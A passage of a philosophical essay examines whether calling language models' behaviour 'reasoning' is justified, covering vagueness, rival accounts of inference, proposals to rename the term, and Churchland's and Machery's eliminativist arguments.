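The argument about boundaries transfers better. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra joked that asking whether a computer can think is no more interesting than asking whether a submarine can swim. Tiuninas takes the joke seriously. Things that swim usually move under their own power and intend to go where they are going. A submarine also moves under its own power, but it has no intentions. We can agree to say that it swims or agree not to, but neither choice teaches us anything about submarines. Tiuninas thinks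 "Is this AI system intelligent?" is the same sort of question and seems deeper only because the word "intelligent" matters more to us.

Aeroplanes support the point. Like submarines, they move under their own power and intend nothing. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but are reluctant to say that submarines swim, and no discovery about aeroplanes explains the difference.

Even if the answer is a decision, some decisions are better than others. Livengood and Sytsma describe an exchange in which Turing objected that mathematicians don't simply invent what "analogous" means. Wittgenstein agreed, since otherwise one could make the word mean "cushion". A new meaning has to be useful to people who learned the old one. By that standard, it would be a bad decision to say that pocket calculators reason about their users' finances.

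The argument from boundaries also has a gap, because a vague word can still apply clearly to many things. The vagueness of "reasoning" therefore doesn't show that it is unclear whether the word applies to language models. To show that, one has to compare the reasonable ways of making the word precise and check whether language models count as reasoning under some but not others.

### Vagueness and sharpenings

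Usage requires that someone with no hair counts as bald and that someone with 100,000 hairs doesn't, but it fixes no exact boundary. Suppose that any cut-off between 5,000 and 20,000 hairs would be a reasonable way to make the word precise. Each of these is an *admissible sharpening*: it decides the unclear cases and leaves the clear ones as they were. A standard philosophical treatment of vagueness, supervaluationism, then sorts sentences as follows:

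- A sentence is determinately true if it is true on every admissible sharpening.
- It is determinately false if it is false on every admissible sharpening.
- Otherwise it is indeterminate.

Someone with 10 hairs is determinately bald. Whether someone with 10,000 hairs is bald is indeterminate, because some cut-offs count them as bald and others don't. Counting their hairs again wouldn't settle it. Yet "they are bald or they aren't" is true wherever the cut-off is placed, even though neither half is determinately true. This may be why people feel that a model must either reason or not. On this treatment they are right, but it doesn't follow that "the model reasons" is determinately true or determinately false.

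Making "reasoning" precise means choosing a list of requirements, because no quantity measures reasoning the way a hair count measures baldness. Philosophers have proposed several lists, and we can compare them by applying each to an imaginary model.

### Four accounts and one model

Suppose someone gives the model two sentences, "If it rained last night, then the streets are wet" and "It rained last night", and it outputs "The streets are wet." Researchers have traced this output to a circuit that matches the second sentence to the "if" part of the first and then copies out the "then" part. The same circuit works on sentences about invented animals. But when a conclusion conflicts with common knowledge, as in "If it rained last night, then the streets are dry", stored facts elsewhere in the network sometimes override the circuit. The researchers have found no state that registers whether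 the premises support the conclusion, and the model's apparent beliefs change with the wording of a question.

Research has found something similar to each of these features. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer that learned to follow chains of assignments in small programs (if a is 5 and b is a, then b is 5). It first used shortcuts tied to particular contents and ended up with a general mechanism. They also cite evidence that language models can form a general circuit for syllogisms, that stored knowledge can override this circuit, and that models' outputs are unstable across prompts.

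The rain example comes from Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012), which uses "inference" to mean a process that starts from beliefs and ends with the thinker adding or giving up some. His taking condition requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion, and to draw the conclusion because of this. The imaginary model doesn't meet this condition because it has no stable beliefs, and nothing in it plays the part of taking one thing to support another.

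In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum want an account of inference that also covers fast, unconscious cases. They call a move from one mental state to another a **bare inferential transition** if it meets three conditions: the states have parts arranged as words are in a sentence, a logical rule built into the system applies to them because of that arrangement, and nothing else intervenes to cause the move. For example, someone who goes from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow" is following a rule that would work for any adjective and noun.

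Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum contrast inference with association. Suppose you learn that bananas are really red, and that pranksters have been showing you yellow ones all your life. If you had been inferring that things were yellow from their being bananas, you would stop. An association between bananas and yellow would persist until repeated experience of one without the other weakened it. They also cite an experiment on unconscious logic in people. Participants saw a sentence of the form "If p then q" for 2.5 seconds, followed by p for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. This made q come to mind more readily. Showing them q instead did not make p come to mind more readily, although the first sentence had mentioned both.

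The imaginary model might meet this standard. Its circuit seems to follow a logical rule, but the researchers would have to show that the states involved have sentence-like parts. The overrides are another difficulty. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow a rule to misfire when another system interrupts it, but they hold that a belief can't stop a built-in rule from operating. Whether the model meets the standard therefore depends partly on whether the stored fact about wet streets counts as a belief or just as interference.

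**Content-independent computation.** Millière and Buckner describe the philosopher Nicholas Shea's distinction between two kinds of computation. A model that puts "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" may rely on a connection between those particular words, in which case its computation is content-specific. A content-independent computation uses the same procedure whatever the subject matter. Shea's distinction is about computation in general, so using it as a test for reasoning is a further step. If we take that step, the imaginary model passes, because its circuit applies the same procedure to streets and invented animals.

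Buckner has proposed a minimum standard for inference that some animals without language can meet. It doesn't require sentence-like representations or logical rules. An animal can make a practical inference by judging how similar its situation is to others, using something like a mental map. As Millière and Buckner apply this standard, a language model meets it if general procedures that are sensitive to structure guide its internal transitions, and it isn't just activating memorised input-output pairs. The imaginary model meets this standard too.

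| Account | Does the imaginary model reason? | Evidence needed to show that a model does |
|---|---|---|
| Taking condition | No | Stable beliefs, and a state that registers support for a conclusion and leads the model to draw it |
| Bare inferential transitions | Unsettled | Internal states with sentence-like parts, and a logical rule that stored beliefs don't switch off |
| Content-independent computation | Yes | The same mechanism at work after researchers change the subject matter |
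| Lower bound for animals | Yes | Success on unfamiliar problems through a general procedure, with stored answers ruled out |

If all four accounts are admissible sharpenings, "The model reasons" is indeterminate, because at least one account gives "yes" and at least one gives "no". The "unsettled" in the table reflects ignorance rather than indeterminacy. Further experiments could settle that entry, but the other three accounts would still disagree.

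The word isn't empty, though. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each input in a gigantic database of stored replies. It fails all four tests, so it determinately doesn't reason. A person who carefully works through a proof passes all four. (As Millière and Buckner point out, language models aren't literally machines of Block's kind, because they produce text that was not in their training data.)

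A defender of one account may reject the others as inadmissible. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think of inference as a natural kind, a real category that science can discover, and on that view a rival account may be false. The taking condition is the most vulnerable of the four. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it can't account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference. In a later paper, Boghossian himself observes that quick inferences like the one about rain seem to involve no state of taking. Without this condition, no answer in the table is "no", and "The model reasons" would then be determinately true if the model turned out to make bare inferential transitions.

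Others keep the condition but weaken it. *Metacognition of inferential transitions* proposes that people appreciate that a conclusion follows by having a feeling of the kind that helps them monitor their own thinking. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, suggests a notion of taking that doesn't require reflection. Researchers could look for something similar in a model, such as an internal signal that tracks whether a conclusion follows and affects whether the model draws it. Some philosophers also require consciousness, which would make the condition stricter.

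So whether the case is indeterminate depends on which accounts of inference we accept, and people tend to choose them with the models already in mind. Tiuninas similarly argues that once people disagree about whether an AI system is creative, choosing a test amounts to choosing an answer. The existing accounts of inference are less open to this suspicion than new definitions would be, because they were devised to explain people and animals.

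### The same argument about "conscious"

In *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, Brown and Papineau explain how a word can be indeterminate for centuries without anybody noticing. Illusionists and their opponents agree that everything in the concrete world is physical. Illusionists say that consciousness doesn't exist, because it would have to be non-physical, while their opponents say that it exists and is physical. Brown and Papineau think that nothing in the meaning of "conscious" makes either side right.

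Brown and Papineau start their explanation with what a concept needs in order to work, which is enough information to single out one thing. Any further information does no harm as long as it is true. For instance, chemists never need to decide whether having a nucleus is part of the concept of an atom, because all atoms have nuclei and the concept picks out the same particles either way. The decision becomes necessary only when an assumption turns out to be false. Astronomers once believed that the stars were fixed in celestial spheres. When they found that there were no spheres, they kept the word "star" and dropped the assumption. By contrast, when physicists found that heat isn't a fluid, they concluded that caloric, the fluid it was supposed to be, didn't exist. Brown and Papineau argue that the earlier meanings of the words would have allowed the opposite choice in each case.

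The same could have happened with "reasoning". Until recently, anything that could write a page of correct argument also had beliefs and could appreciate that one claim supported another, so nobody had to decide whether either was part of what "reasoning" meant. Language models can now write such a page, but it is doubtful whether they have beliefs or can appreciate that one claim supports another.

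But the two cases differ in what a strict reading implies. If consciousness has to be non-physical, and nothing is non-physical, then nobody is conscious. If reasoning requires taking premises to support a conclusion, people still reason, so the strict reading implies only that models don't, and we can keep the concept.

The philosophers Brown and Papineau discuss agree about every fact about the physical world, but people who disagree about language models often disagree about facts too, such as whether a model relies on general procedures or on patterns it has memorised. Some of the dispute about language models would therefore remain even if everyone adopted one definition.

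Brown and Papineau recommend asking the important questions without using the disputed word. Someone who wonders whether free will is compatible with physical law can ask whether people deserve blame if physical laws govern all their choices. Similarly, someone deciding whether to trust a model with legal arguments can ask whether it would reach the same conclusion if the parties' names were swapped, without first settling whether it "reasons".

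### Why vague words survive

None of this gives a reason to drop the word, since nearly every useful word is vague. Brown and Papineau treat elimination as a separate, practical question, and they accept that practical reasons can be strong. If the persecutors at Salem had come to believe that the women on trial had no magical powers, it would have been perverse to go on calling them witches, even if the meaning of "witch" had left the matter open. But they doubt that the practical case favours eliminating "conscious".

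We can keep using the word "bald" because its vagueness causes few problems. Most heads are clear cases, and not much depends on the others. Baldness also varies along roughly one dimension, so anyone who hears that a borderline man is bald can expect him to have little hair. The vagueness of "reasoning" causes more problems, because the borderline cases are systems that more than a billion people use, and the accounts differ in what they require as well as how much. On hearing that the imaginary model reasons, one person may expect it to have beliefs and another may expect it to cope with unfamiliar subjects, but it would meet only one of these expectations.

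An argument from vagueness also needs the premise that the unclarity misleads people about cases they care about, and this gives the eliminativist that premise. But it supports splitting the word at least as well as dropping it. "Jade" turned out to cover two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Mineralogists use the two names, and jewellers have kept "jade". Philosophers of inference have begun to make similar distinctions. Boghossian now distinguishes grades of inference, with separate grades for quick inference in adults and for inference in children. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reserve the name "rich inferential transitions" for transitions that the thinker is disposed to endorse.

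Once we separate the senses of "reason", most of the indeterminacy about the imaginary model goes away. The model clearly carries out content-independent computations and clearly doesn't meet the taking condition. The general word is still useful in clear cases, as when we say that Block's machine doesn't reason.

Splitting the term works only as long as people keep the qualifications. LaCroix and colleagues' complaint about "reasoning" in titles would still apply unless writers used the longer names there too.

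## Calling it "inference": proposals to rename what models do

Some critics of the word "reasoning" would rather replace it than split it into several senses, because writers tend to drop qualifications. Their complaint is older than language models. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) objected to "wishful mnemonics", his term for the names AI researchers gave the parts of their programs after abilities they hoped the programs would have.

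A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND takes for granted what they were supposed to show, and McDermott thought the programmer was the person most likely to be misled. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and then seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it implements some part of understanding. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes this passage and finds the same habit decades later, for example in IBM's claim on its website that its Watson program "understands context and nuance in seven languages". Researchers also name benchmarks after the skills they hope to test, so a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark can sound like proof that a model reasons.

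Renaming works as a test because a program runs the same way whether its main loop is called UNDERSTAND or G0034. If the program seems less impressive afterwards, the old name was part of the reason it seemed impressive. A modern equivalent is the "enable_thinking" setting in the Qwen 3 models, which LaCroix and colleagues mention. It makes the models write longer intermediate text, and would do the same if it were called G0034.

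McDermott's advice is milder than eliminativism, though. It lets a programmer use the word again after showing that the loop does some part of what understanding involves. That assumes "understanding" has a definite enough meaning for someone to show this. The advice is also harder to follow with a language model, because nobody wrote a routine for reasoning that could be renamed. "Reasoning" refers either to text the model outputs or to a process that researchers have only partly traced, and anyone who proposes a new name has to say which of these it is for.

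### Højer's case for "inference"

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, proposes that researchers say "inference" instead of "reasoning". Højer starts with definitions of reasoning, most of which describe something like thinking about a subject logically and systematically to reach a conclusion. Huang and Chang's 2023 survey of research on language models gives two such definitions, then separates formal reasoning, which follows rules, from informal reasoning, which relies on intuition, experience and common sense. Højer concludes that it isn't at all clear what "reasoning" means.

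Meanwhile, researchers had started to apply the word "reasoning" to a style of output. After the paper on step-by-step prompting by Wei and colleagues, another paper described language models as "zero-shot reasoners", meaning that they could produce the steps without worked examples. Højer thinks "reasoning" came to mean a format in which intermediate text precedes an answer, while the definitions still described a logical process.

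To show that the definitions don't fit, Højer describes a language model as a Markov process, a standard object in probability theory. A model has a finite vocabulary and can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, say L of them. The probabilities it assigns to the next token depend on those L tokens and on nothing earlier. This makes the model a Markov chain of order L. The rule that turns a context into probabilities is its kernel, which Højer writes as κ:

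κ(y | x) = the probability that y comes next, given the context x

The program produces text by applying the same kernel over and over, with no separate operation for reasoning. If "sat" is the most probable word after "The cat", and the program always picks the most probable word, it will end up with the same text whether a user gives it "The cat" or "The cat sat".

Training on text pushes the kernel towards the statistics of that text. People often argue validly in writing, so the kernel picks up logical regularities, but nothing in this training ensures that it follows them in every context. Højer therefore describes a model's apparent logic as a set of approximate regularities that are not guaranteed to hold.

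### Two measures and a toy example

Højer defines two numbers that say how approximate the regularities are. One, ε, measures sensitivity to rewording. Some changes to a context leave its logic alone, such as putting the premises in a different order. If t(x) is the context after a change of this kind, then ε is a limit on how far the model's probabilities move:

½ × (the sum over all y of |κ(y | x) − κ(y | t(x))|) ≤ ε, for every such change t

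The other number, δ, measures unreliability on a rule of logic. An example is modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". The model has to give the right conclusion a high enough probability every time the rule applies, including after rewording:

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ, whenever y follows from x by the rule

A model that always drew the right conclusion with certainty would score 0 on both. To see how the numbers work for a less perfect one, take the context "If the lamp is on, the fuse is good. The lamp is on. So the fuse is". All the probabilities in this table are invented:

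| Version of the context | "good" | "blown" | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Premises in reverse order | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Nonsense words for "lamp" and "fuse" | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Reversing the premises changes the three probabilities by 0.12, 0.09 and 0.03, and half of that sum is 0.12. The nonsense words change them by 0.30, 0.19 and 0.11, and half of that sum is 0.30. The limit ε has to cover both changes, so it is 0.30. The lowest probability for the right conclusion is 0.60, so δ is 0.40. Someone who tested only the original wording would have put δ at 0.10 and thought the model much more reliable than it is.

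These measures are the most useful part of the proposal. One question about ε, for example, is whether a model would reach the same legal conclusion if the parties' names were swapped. Højer planned to try the measures on small models trained on artificial data, but the paper doesn't report results from any such tests.

These measures would need repairs first. Imagine a model that gives "good" a probability of 0.99 and "blown" a probability of 0.01 whenever the words "is good" appear in the context. It scores almost perfectly on the three versions of the lamp example, with an ε of 0 and a δ of 0.01. But it would give the same probabilities after reading that the lamp is *off*, when nothing follows about the fuse. A fair test must therefore include invalid arguments, which Højer's definition of δ leaves out. The measures also compare words rather than meanings, so a model that switched from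 "good" to "fine" would seem to have changed its conclusion. A reasoning model usually starts its reply with a trace, so researchers would have to compare its final answers over many runs, not the next token.

### Does finite memory rule out logic?

Højer also argues that language models don't reason in the sense of the definitions, and the case for the new name relies on this denial.

The Markov description does little to support the denial. It can't show that a system lacks logic, because a flawless logic program fits it too. An ordinary computer program could search the last L tokens for an "if" sentence and a statement of its first half, then output its second half without ever making a mistake. That program is also a Markov kernel of order L, one that puts all the probability on a single token each time.

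A finite memory is also less of a restriction than it sounds. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and room for 100,000 of them, the number of possible full-length contexts has about 470,000 digits. The context also includes the model's own trace. Human memory is finite too, and nobody takes that to show that people can't reason. (Højer accepts that simple Markov models are much less expressive than modern language models, and uses the comparison as an illustration.)

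Højer's point about guarantees is stronger, since training on text doesn't guarantee consistency. But people aren't guaranteed to be consistent either. Højer cites the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman for the principle that a rational person's decisions shouldn't depend on irrelevant differences. Their experiments famously showed that people's decisions often depend on how the options are worded. If any ε above 0 ruled out reasoning, it would rule out most human reasoning. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue more generally that people should hold models to the same standards as humans.

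The lack of a guarantee also leaves open what a particular model has learned. Højer says that models trained to match a body of text "instead reproduce regularities" in it, and takes this to be different from logical inference. This comes close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, treating the objective that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does. Hussain and colleagues show what is wrong with this reasoning by applying it to people. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, so by the same logic we are "just next-child producers", though we also write symphonies and do our taxes. They acknowledge that our ancestors' environment may have been richer than a collection of text, but the comparison only has to show that a simple objective can produce a system that does complicated things. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job,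 Not Its Species* adds that brains also learn partly by predicting what their senses will register next.

Later training widens the gap in the argument. When developers reward a model for correct answers to mathematics problems, as DeepSeek did, a logical slip that leads to a wrong answer lowers the model's reward. Højer mentions this kind of training, but the argument from the objective covers only training to match text.

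Højer has better evidence in experiments where models solve a problem and then fail after an irrelevant change to it. Relying on these results isn't a fallacy, because they are about trained models. Millière and Buckner describe a careful sceptic who thinks that language models do well on problems similar to their training examples and fail on problems further away. That view makes predictions, so further experiments could refute it. Højer's version would be harder to refute. Højer treats failures under rewording as a sign that the apparent reasoning isn't real, but says that the proposed measures would show only how stable the kernel is. A bad score would then count against reasoning but a perfect score wouldn't count in favour of it, so the definition would rule out reasoning whatever the measurements showed.

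### "Inference" is a cognitive word too

Someone who agrees that language models don't reason might still hesitate to call what they do "inference". Højer prefers the term because it has exact technical meanings and, supposedly, no psychological associations. In statistics it means drawing a general conclusion from a sample, while in machine learning it usually means prediction.

But philosophers have long used "inference" for something that happens in a mind. Boghossian's taking condition, for example, says that inference requires a thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion. A philosopher who read that language models perform inference could therefore credit them with more than if the paper had said "reasoning".

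The engineering sense has the opposite problem of covering too much. Engineers say "inference" whenever someone runs a trained model on an input, whether the model is proving a theorem, writing a limerick or labeling a photograph of a cat. People who say that a model "reasoned" usually mean only some of these cases, so they would need another term for them. Højer supplies one by saying that research should aim at "logical and systematic inference", which is close to the paper's initial definition of reasoning but leaves out thinking.

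LaCroix and colleagues share Højer's concern about loaded words and include "inference" in their list of "hype-laden" terms. They replace it with a literal description of running a trained model once to get an output.

### Caveats, titles and literal descriptions

Their word "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", means using a technical term while benefiting from its everyday associations. They compare it to the political dogwhistle, a phrase that carries one message for the general public and another for a particular group, and that people can repeat without knowing its history.

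LaCroix and colleagues don't think that the caveat in the paper by Wei and colleagues makes up for "Elicits Reasoning" in its title, because different audiences understand "reasoning" differently. Specialists who share a narrow definition can use the word among themselves without much harm. Journalists, investors and officials are likely to meet the word without the definition, and researchers can foresee how they will understand it. LaCroix and colleagues therefore hold researchers responsible for the misunderstanding, and say that footnotes and scare quotes don't remove that responsibility. They compare this with Darwinism, where the everyday meanings of words such as "fitness" and "superiority" contributed to terrible social policies.

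They recommend that researchers, especially those at the most influential companies, use precise, literal descriptions, and that journalists do the same even if it makes their stories less exciting. They accept some metaphors. The vocabulary of reward and learning passed from psychology to computer science and then helped neuroscientists understand what dopamine neurons do, without misleading anyone. They also offer a translation table for people who talk to the press or policymakers, intended as an aid rather than a set of rules.

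Literal wording works well for the title of Wei and colleagues' paper. "Writing Intermediate Steps Improves Language Models' Answers" would have stated the finding and arguably told readers more than the actual title does. "Chain of thought" is also easy to replace, because it refers to text that anyone can point to. Computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls this text "intermediate tokens" and wants people to stop describing it as thinking.

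The table's terms for the process behind the text have problems. It replaces "reasoning" with "multi-step pattern completion over learned representations", which isn't neutral, because much of the disagreement is about whether models do anything more than complete patterns. It replaces "hallucination" with "output divergence from training distribution", which looks wrong as well as partisan. A popular myth may be common in the training text, and a true sentence that nobody has written before may be quite unlike it. G0034 avoided this problem because it had no meaning. A descriptive name for the process needs a correct theory of it, and people are arguing about the word partly because they don't have one.

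Changing one noun would also leave most of the loaded language in place. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) examined the first 100 abstracts from that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Of the 81 that dealt with language models, 32 used human-like terms. The paper sorts wording into three grades, the middle one for descriptions that are correct but easy to misread. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that even the verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" casts the program as a speaker, and avoiding every "says" would be tiresome.

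### "So-called reasoning"

Some would keep the word but attach a warning to it. In *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2026) suggests "so-called reasoning" and "fake thinking trace". She thinks there was never a good reason to call the text a model produces "reasoning", except that reasoning is what researchers wished they could see. She complains that she now has to write "human participants" because readers otherwise assume that the participants are AI agents.

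Yet Hullman also finds it unscientific to declare that only humans can reason or have beliefs. She sees no non-arbitrary line between systems that really have beliefs and systems that are merely convenient to treat as if they did. Nobody directly observes a person's beliefs either. Researchers who study decisions ask people questions, infer probabilities from the answers, and call those the person's beliefs. She quotes John McCarthy, a founder of AI, who wrote in 1983 that describing a machine in mental terms is a good idea when it lets us say something we can't say as conveniently in another way.

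She worries that people don't notice when they stop treating a program *as if* it understood and start believing that it does. McCarthy was thinking mostly of people who wanted to predict or debug a program. But someone who is suicidal and turns to a chatbot may be worse off for assuming that it understands their situation.

"So-called reasoning" fits Hullman's doubts better than "fake reasoning" does. "Fake reasoning" implies that real reasoning is something else and that models don't do it, which assumes a line that Hullman says we can't draw. "So-called reasoning" only signals that the speaker isn't vouching for the word, which is close in spirit to McDermott's probation. But it works like scare quotes, so LaCroix and colleagues would presumably say that it does little to change how the public understands the word.

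### Does the wording change what readers think?

The Quanta Magazine essay quotes McDermott's passage with approval but keeps using "reasoning" without scare quotes. It compares the word to "horsepower", which is harmless because nobody concludes from it that a car contains horses. Researchers can test whether human-like descriptions of AI lead readers to false conclusions, and a few have.

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people to choose between imaginary AI products in eight pairs, such as two health apps or two drones. Each product had two short descriptions, one with human-like wording and one without. In each pair, participants saw one randomly chosen product described in human-like terms and the other in plain terms. They then said which they would trust more, which would give its users better output, or both.

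Overall, participants were no more likely to choose the product with the human-like description. The combination of product type and wording seemed to matter more. Participants explained their choices by mentioning things like how much was at stake or picking the lesser of two evils.

One result points the other way, for the wording most like "reasoning", which presented the product as something that knows, believes or decides. In the first of the two studies, which had 333 participants, people chose products with this wording in 363 of 642 decisions (about 57%) about which product they would personally trust. The preference is modest, but more than chance would explain. All the products with this wording in that study were recommendation systems or personal assistants, so the effect may not extend to others. In their second study, Inie and colleagues switched the types of wording between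 products to avoid reading too much into results like this one.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used longer and more realistic texts. Participants, all US residents, read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles about either language models or recommendation systems. The researchers had edited the excerpts into two versions. In one, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

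After excluding people who did badly on a reading test, Hou and colleagues had 718 participants in these groups. The two versions did not have substantially different effects, and a statistical comparison of the hypotheses favoured the conclusion that the wording had little or no immediate effect. To check that the experiment was sensitive enough to detect a change, the researchers gave another 97 people articles about the dangers of AI. Those articles did shift people's views, and the participants then described a chatbot in more human-like terms.

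These results count against the practical case for dropping the word, but they don't refute it. If human-like interpretations of such terms are "virtually guaranteed", as LaCroix and colleagues say, one might expect several pages of human-like wording to have a visible effect. But the people in the plain-wording groups had presumably heard for years that AI thinks and learns, so the experiments measured only the effect of a little more such wording, and Hou and colleagues accept that repeated exposure could work differently. The experiments also didn't test the most relevant question, which is whether the word changes what people expect a model to get right. A reader who sees "reasoning" can keep the same opinion about safety testing and still conclude that the model would answer a problem correctly if the names in it were changed. To find out, researchers would have to describe the same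 model as "reasoning" to some people and as "writing intermediate text" to others, then ask both groups which problems they expect it to get right.

It's also possible that people get their ideas about AI mostly from using it. In the 1960s, users of a simple chatbot called ELIZA credited it with understanding because of its replies. If conversation has that effect, new terms in papers and newspapers may do little to change how people think about AI while the models keep writing "wait" and "let me check".

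## Churchland's case against belief and the demand for a replacement

Critics who want to say "inference" or "intermediate tokens" instead of "reasoning" have offered new words but not yet a new theory. The difference matters in the best-known eliminativist argument in philosophy. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), Paul Churchland argued that beliefs and desires may not exist, and he expected a better theory to take their place.

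### Belief as part of a theory

Churchland starts from the claim that folk psychology is a theory in the same sense as a theory in physics. We explain what people do by relying on rough laws, and one of his examples is a law about reasoning:

If someone believes that p, and believes that if p then q, then, barring confusion or distraction, they believe that q.

He compares it with the gas law, which gives a gas's temperature from its pressure P, its volume V and its quantity μ, with R as a constant:

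temperature = PV / μR

We describe the physical states of a gas with numbers, so the gas law connects them through arithmetic. The law about belief connects mental states through logic because we describe them with propositions, such as "it rained last night".

If folk psychology is a theory, it could be false. Common sense once held, wrongly, that a moving object soon comes to rest if nothing pushes it. Looking inward doesn't settle the matter, because people describe what they find in the theory's own terms. Churchland compares our certainty that we have beliefs with the ancients' certainty that a sphere of stars turned around them every day.

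He then argues that folk psychology is a poor theory because it doesn't explain why we sleep, what mental illness is, or how someone running across a field catches a ball. Learning is especially hard for it to explain. If learning means storing beliefs, a baby must be able to store them before it can learn anything, but forming and storing beliefs is itself a skill that babies learn.

Folk psychology has also stagnated, according to Churchland, and we are hardly better at explaining one another than Sophocles was. Its territory has even shrunk. People used to think that the wind could be angry and the moon jealous, and only in the last two or three thousand years have they limited such explanations to humans and other higher animals. (Chatbots have partly reversed this. A follower of Churchland might see a return to the angry wind, but nobody could predict much from the moon's jealousy, while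 supposing that a chatbot "wants" to finish a task often does help people guess what it will do next.)

Finally, folk psychology fits badly with the rest of science. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience combine into one account of what a human being is, and so far beliefs have no place in it. Churchland concludes only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination.

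### The alchemist's defence

Defenders of folk psychology reply that a theory can be incomplete without being false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also argue that folk psychology has inspired productive research in scientific psychology, and that its success at predicting what people do would be hard to explain if nobody had beliefs.

Churchland answers the argument from success by saying that bad theories can seem to work. Alchemists believed that spirits such as "mercury" and "sulphur" gave substances their properties, and they had some control over metals. He thinks this control came mostly from practical skills they learned from a master and owed little to their theory.

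He also imagines an alchemist who hears about modern chemistry and redefines "ensouled by mercury" as any state that makes a substance reflect light and melt when heated. Nobody could refute the theory after that. Churchland thinks that philosophers who define beliefs purely by their causes and effects protect folk psychology in the same way. Likewise, if someone defined "reasoning" as whatever gets a system from a problem to a correct solution, no discovery about how language models work could show that they don't reason.

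The alchemy comparison has a weakness, though, because alchemy looked bad next to a chemistry that already worked, while Churchland had no finished neuroscience to compare with folk psychology. In *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat*, van der Burg and Eardley (2000) call this a "hidden promissory note" in his argument. They also reject its starting point, that folk psychology is an empirical theory.

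### What was supposed to come next

Churchland sketches three possible successors to folk psychology. In one, neuroscientists describe the brain's states as "solids" in a space of four or five dimensions, with laws for how the solids move and interact. A sentence someone would agree to is like a shadow of one of these solids. It carries some information about the solid, so people can use it to communicate, but the laws don't apply to it.

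In Churchland's second scenario, people learn a new language, modelled on the brain's workings, whose sentences are neither true nor false. In the third, implants connect brains directly. Churchland estimates that the two halves of a brain can exchange at least 200 million bits a second, while spoken English carries fewer than 500. If separate brains could communicate like that, people might give up speech altogether.

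These are deliberately speculative, but they show what he meant by elimination. He wasn't asking anyone to stop saying "belief" in 1981. He allowed that people might go on talking about beliefs after scientists had given them up, because "old ways die hard".

A successor to folk psychology might arrive sooner for language models than for brains, since researchers can read every weight in a network and rerun it as often as they like. But their findings so far don't look much like the solids Churchland imagined. Researchers who traced how a model added 36 and 59 found that it didn't use the schoolbook method, but they still described the parts of its computation by what those parts represented. This corrects the folk account of how the model adds while keeping the idea that its internal states represent things. Philosophers call this kind of outcome, in which only part of folk psychology survives,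 "revisionary materialism".

### Dropping a word because it covers too much

Edouard Machery's *Doing without Concepts* (2009) argues for dropping the word "concept" as psychologists use it, and the argument doesn't depend on future science. Someone's knowledge of dogs might include a summary of what dogs are typically like (a prototype), memories of particular dogs (exemplars), and an understanding of why dogs behave as they do (a theory). Machery thinks people typically have all three for a single category and use them in different ways.

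Machery argues that the interesting generalisations are about prototypes, exemplars or theories, not concepts as such, so psychologists should use those three narrower terms and drop "concept". He adds in *Précis of Doing without Concepts* that after twenty years of controversy there is little sign of agreement about what concepts are.

The reviewer of *Doing Without Concepts* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks the book's evidence falls far short of supporting such a drastic conclusion. *How to cut a concept?* (2010) finds a tension in the argument, because Machery also says that a single ability, such as sorting things into categories, can draw on several of the three kinds. If it does, psychologists who study that ability may still want a word that covers them all.

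Machery's test is easy to apply to "reasoning" in language models. A model that multiplies digit by digit has more chances to go wrong as the numbers get longer, but this isn't true of a model that recalls a memorised product. The generalisation therefore holds for step-by-step procedures but not for reasoning in general, if "reasoning" includes recall. Researchers who want to predict errors would do better to use the narrower term "step-by-step procedure".

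But Machery's test may be too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if psychologists had to give up every category that groups unlike things, they would also lose "memory" and "inference". An eliminativist who uses the test to deny that language models reason would then have trouble keeping "reasoning" for people.

In *The Concept of Democracy* (2023), the philosopher Herman Cappelen offers a general theory of when to abandon a word. He argues that "democracy" and "democratic" are so defective that we should stop using them, and that better terms are easy to find. A dispute about whether a country is democratic could become several clearer ones, for example about who can vote and whether courts can overrule the government.

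Cappelen is more willing to apply mental words to AI. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes an argument by Cappelen and Josh Dever that language models have desires. They list typical features of desire, such as acting to bring something about and paying attention to information about it, and hold that a system has desires if it has enough of these features.

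### The case for waiting

Churchland expected a replacement, and Machery and Cappelen think that we already have one. Someone who wants to drop "reasoning" now, with nothing to put in its place, is asking for more than any of them. The replacement-first argument against doing this is simple:

1. The word "reasoning" does useful jobs when people apply it to language models.
2. Nothing else can yet do all of those jobs.
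3. We shouldn't give up a useful word until something else can do its jobs.
4. So we should keep "reasoning" for now.

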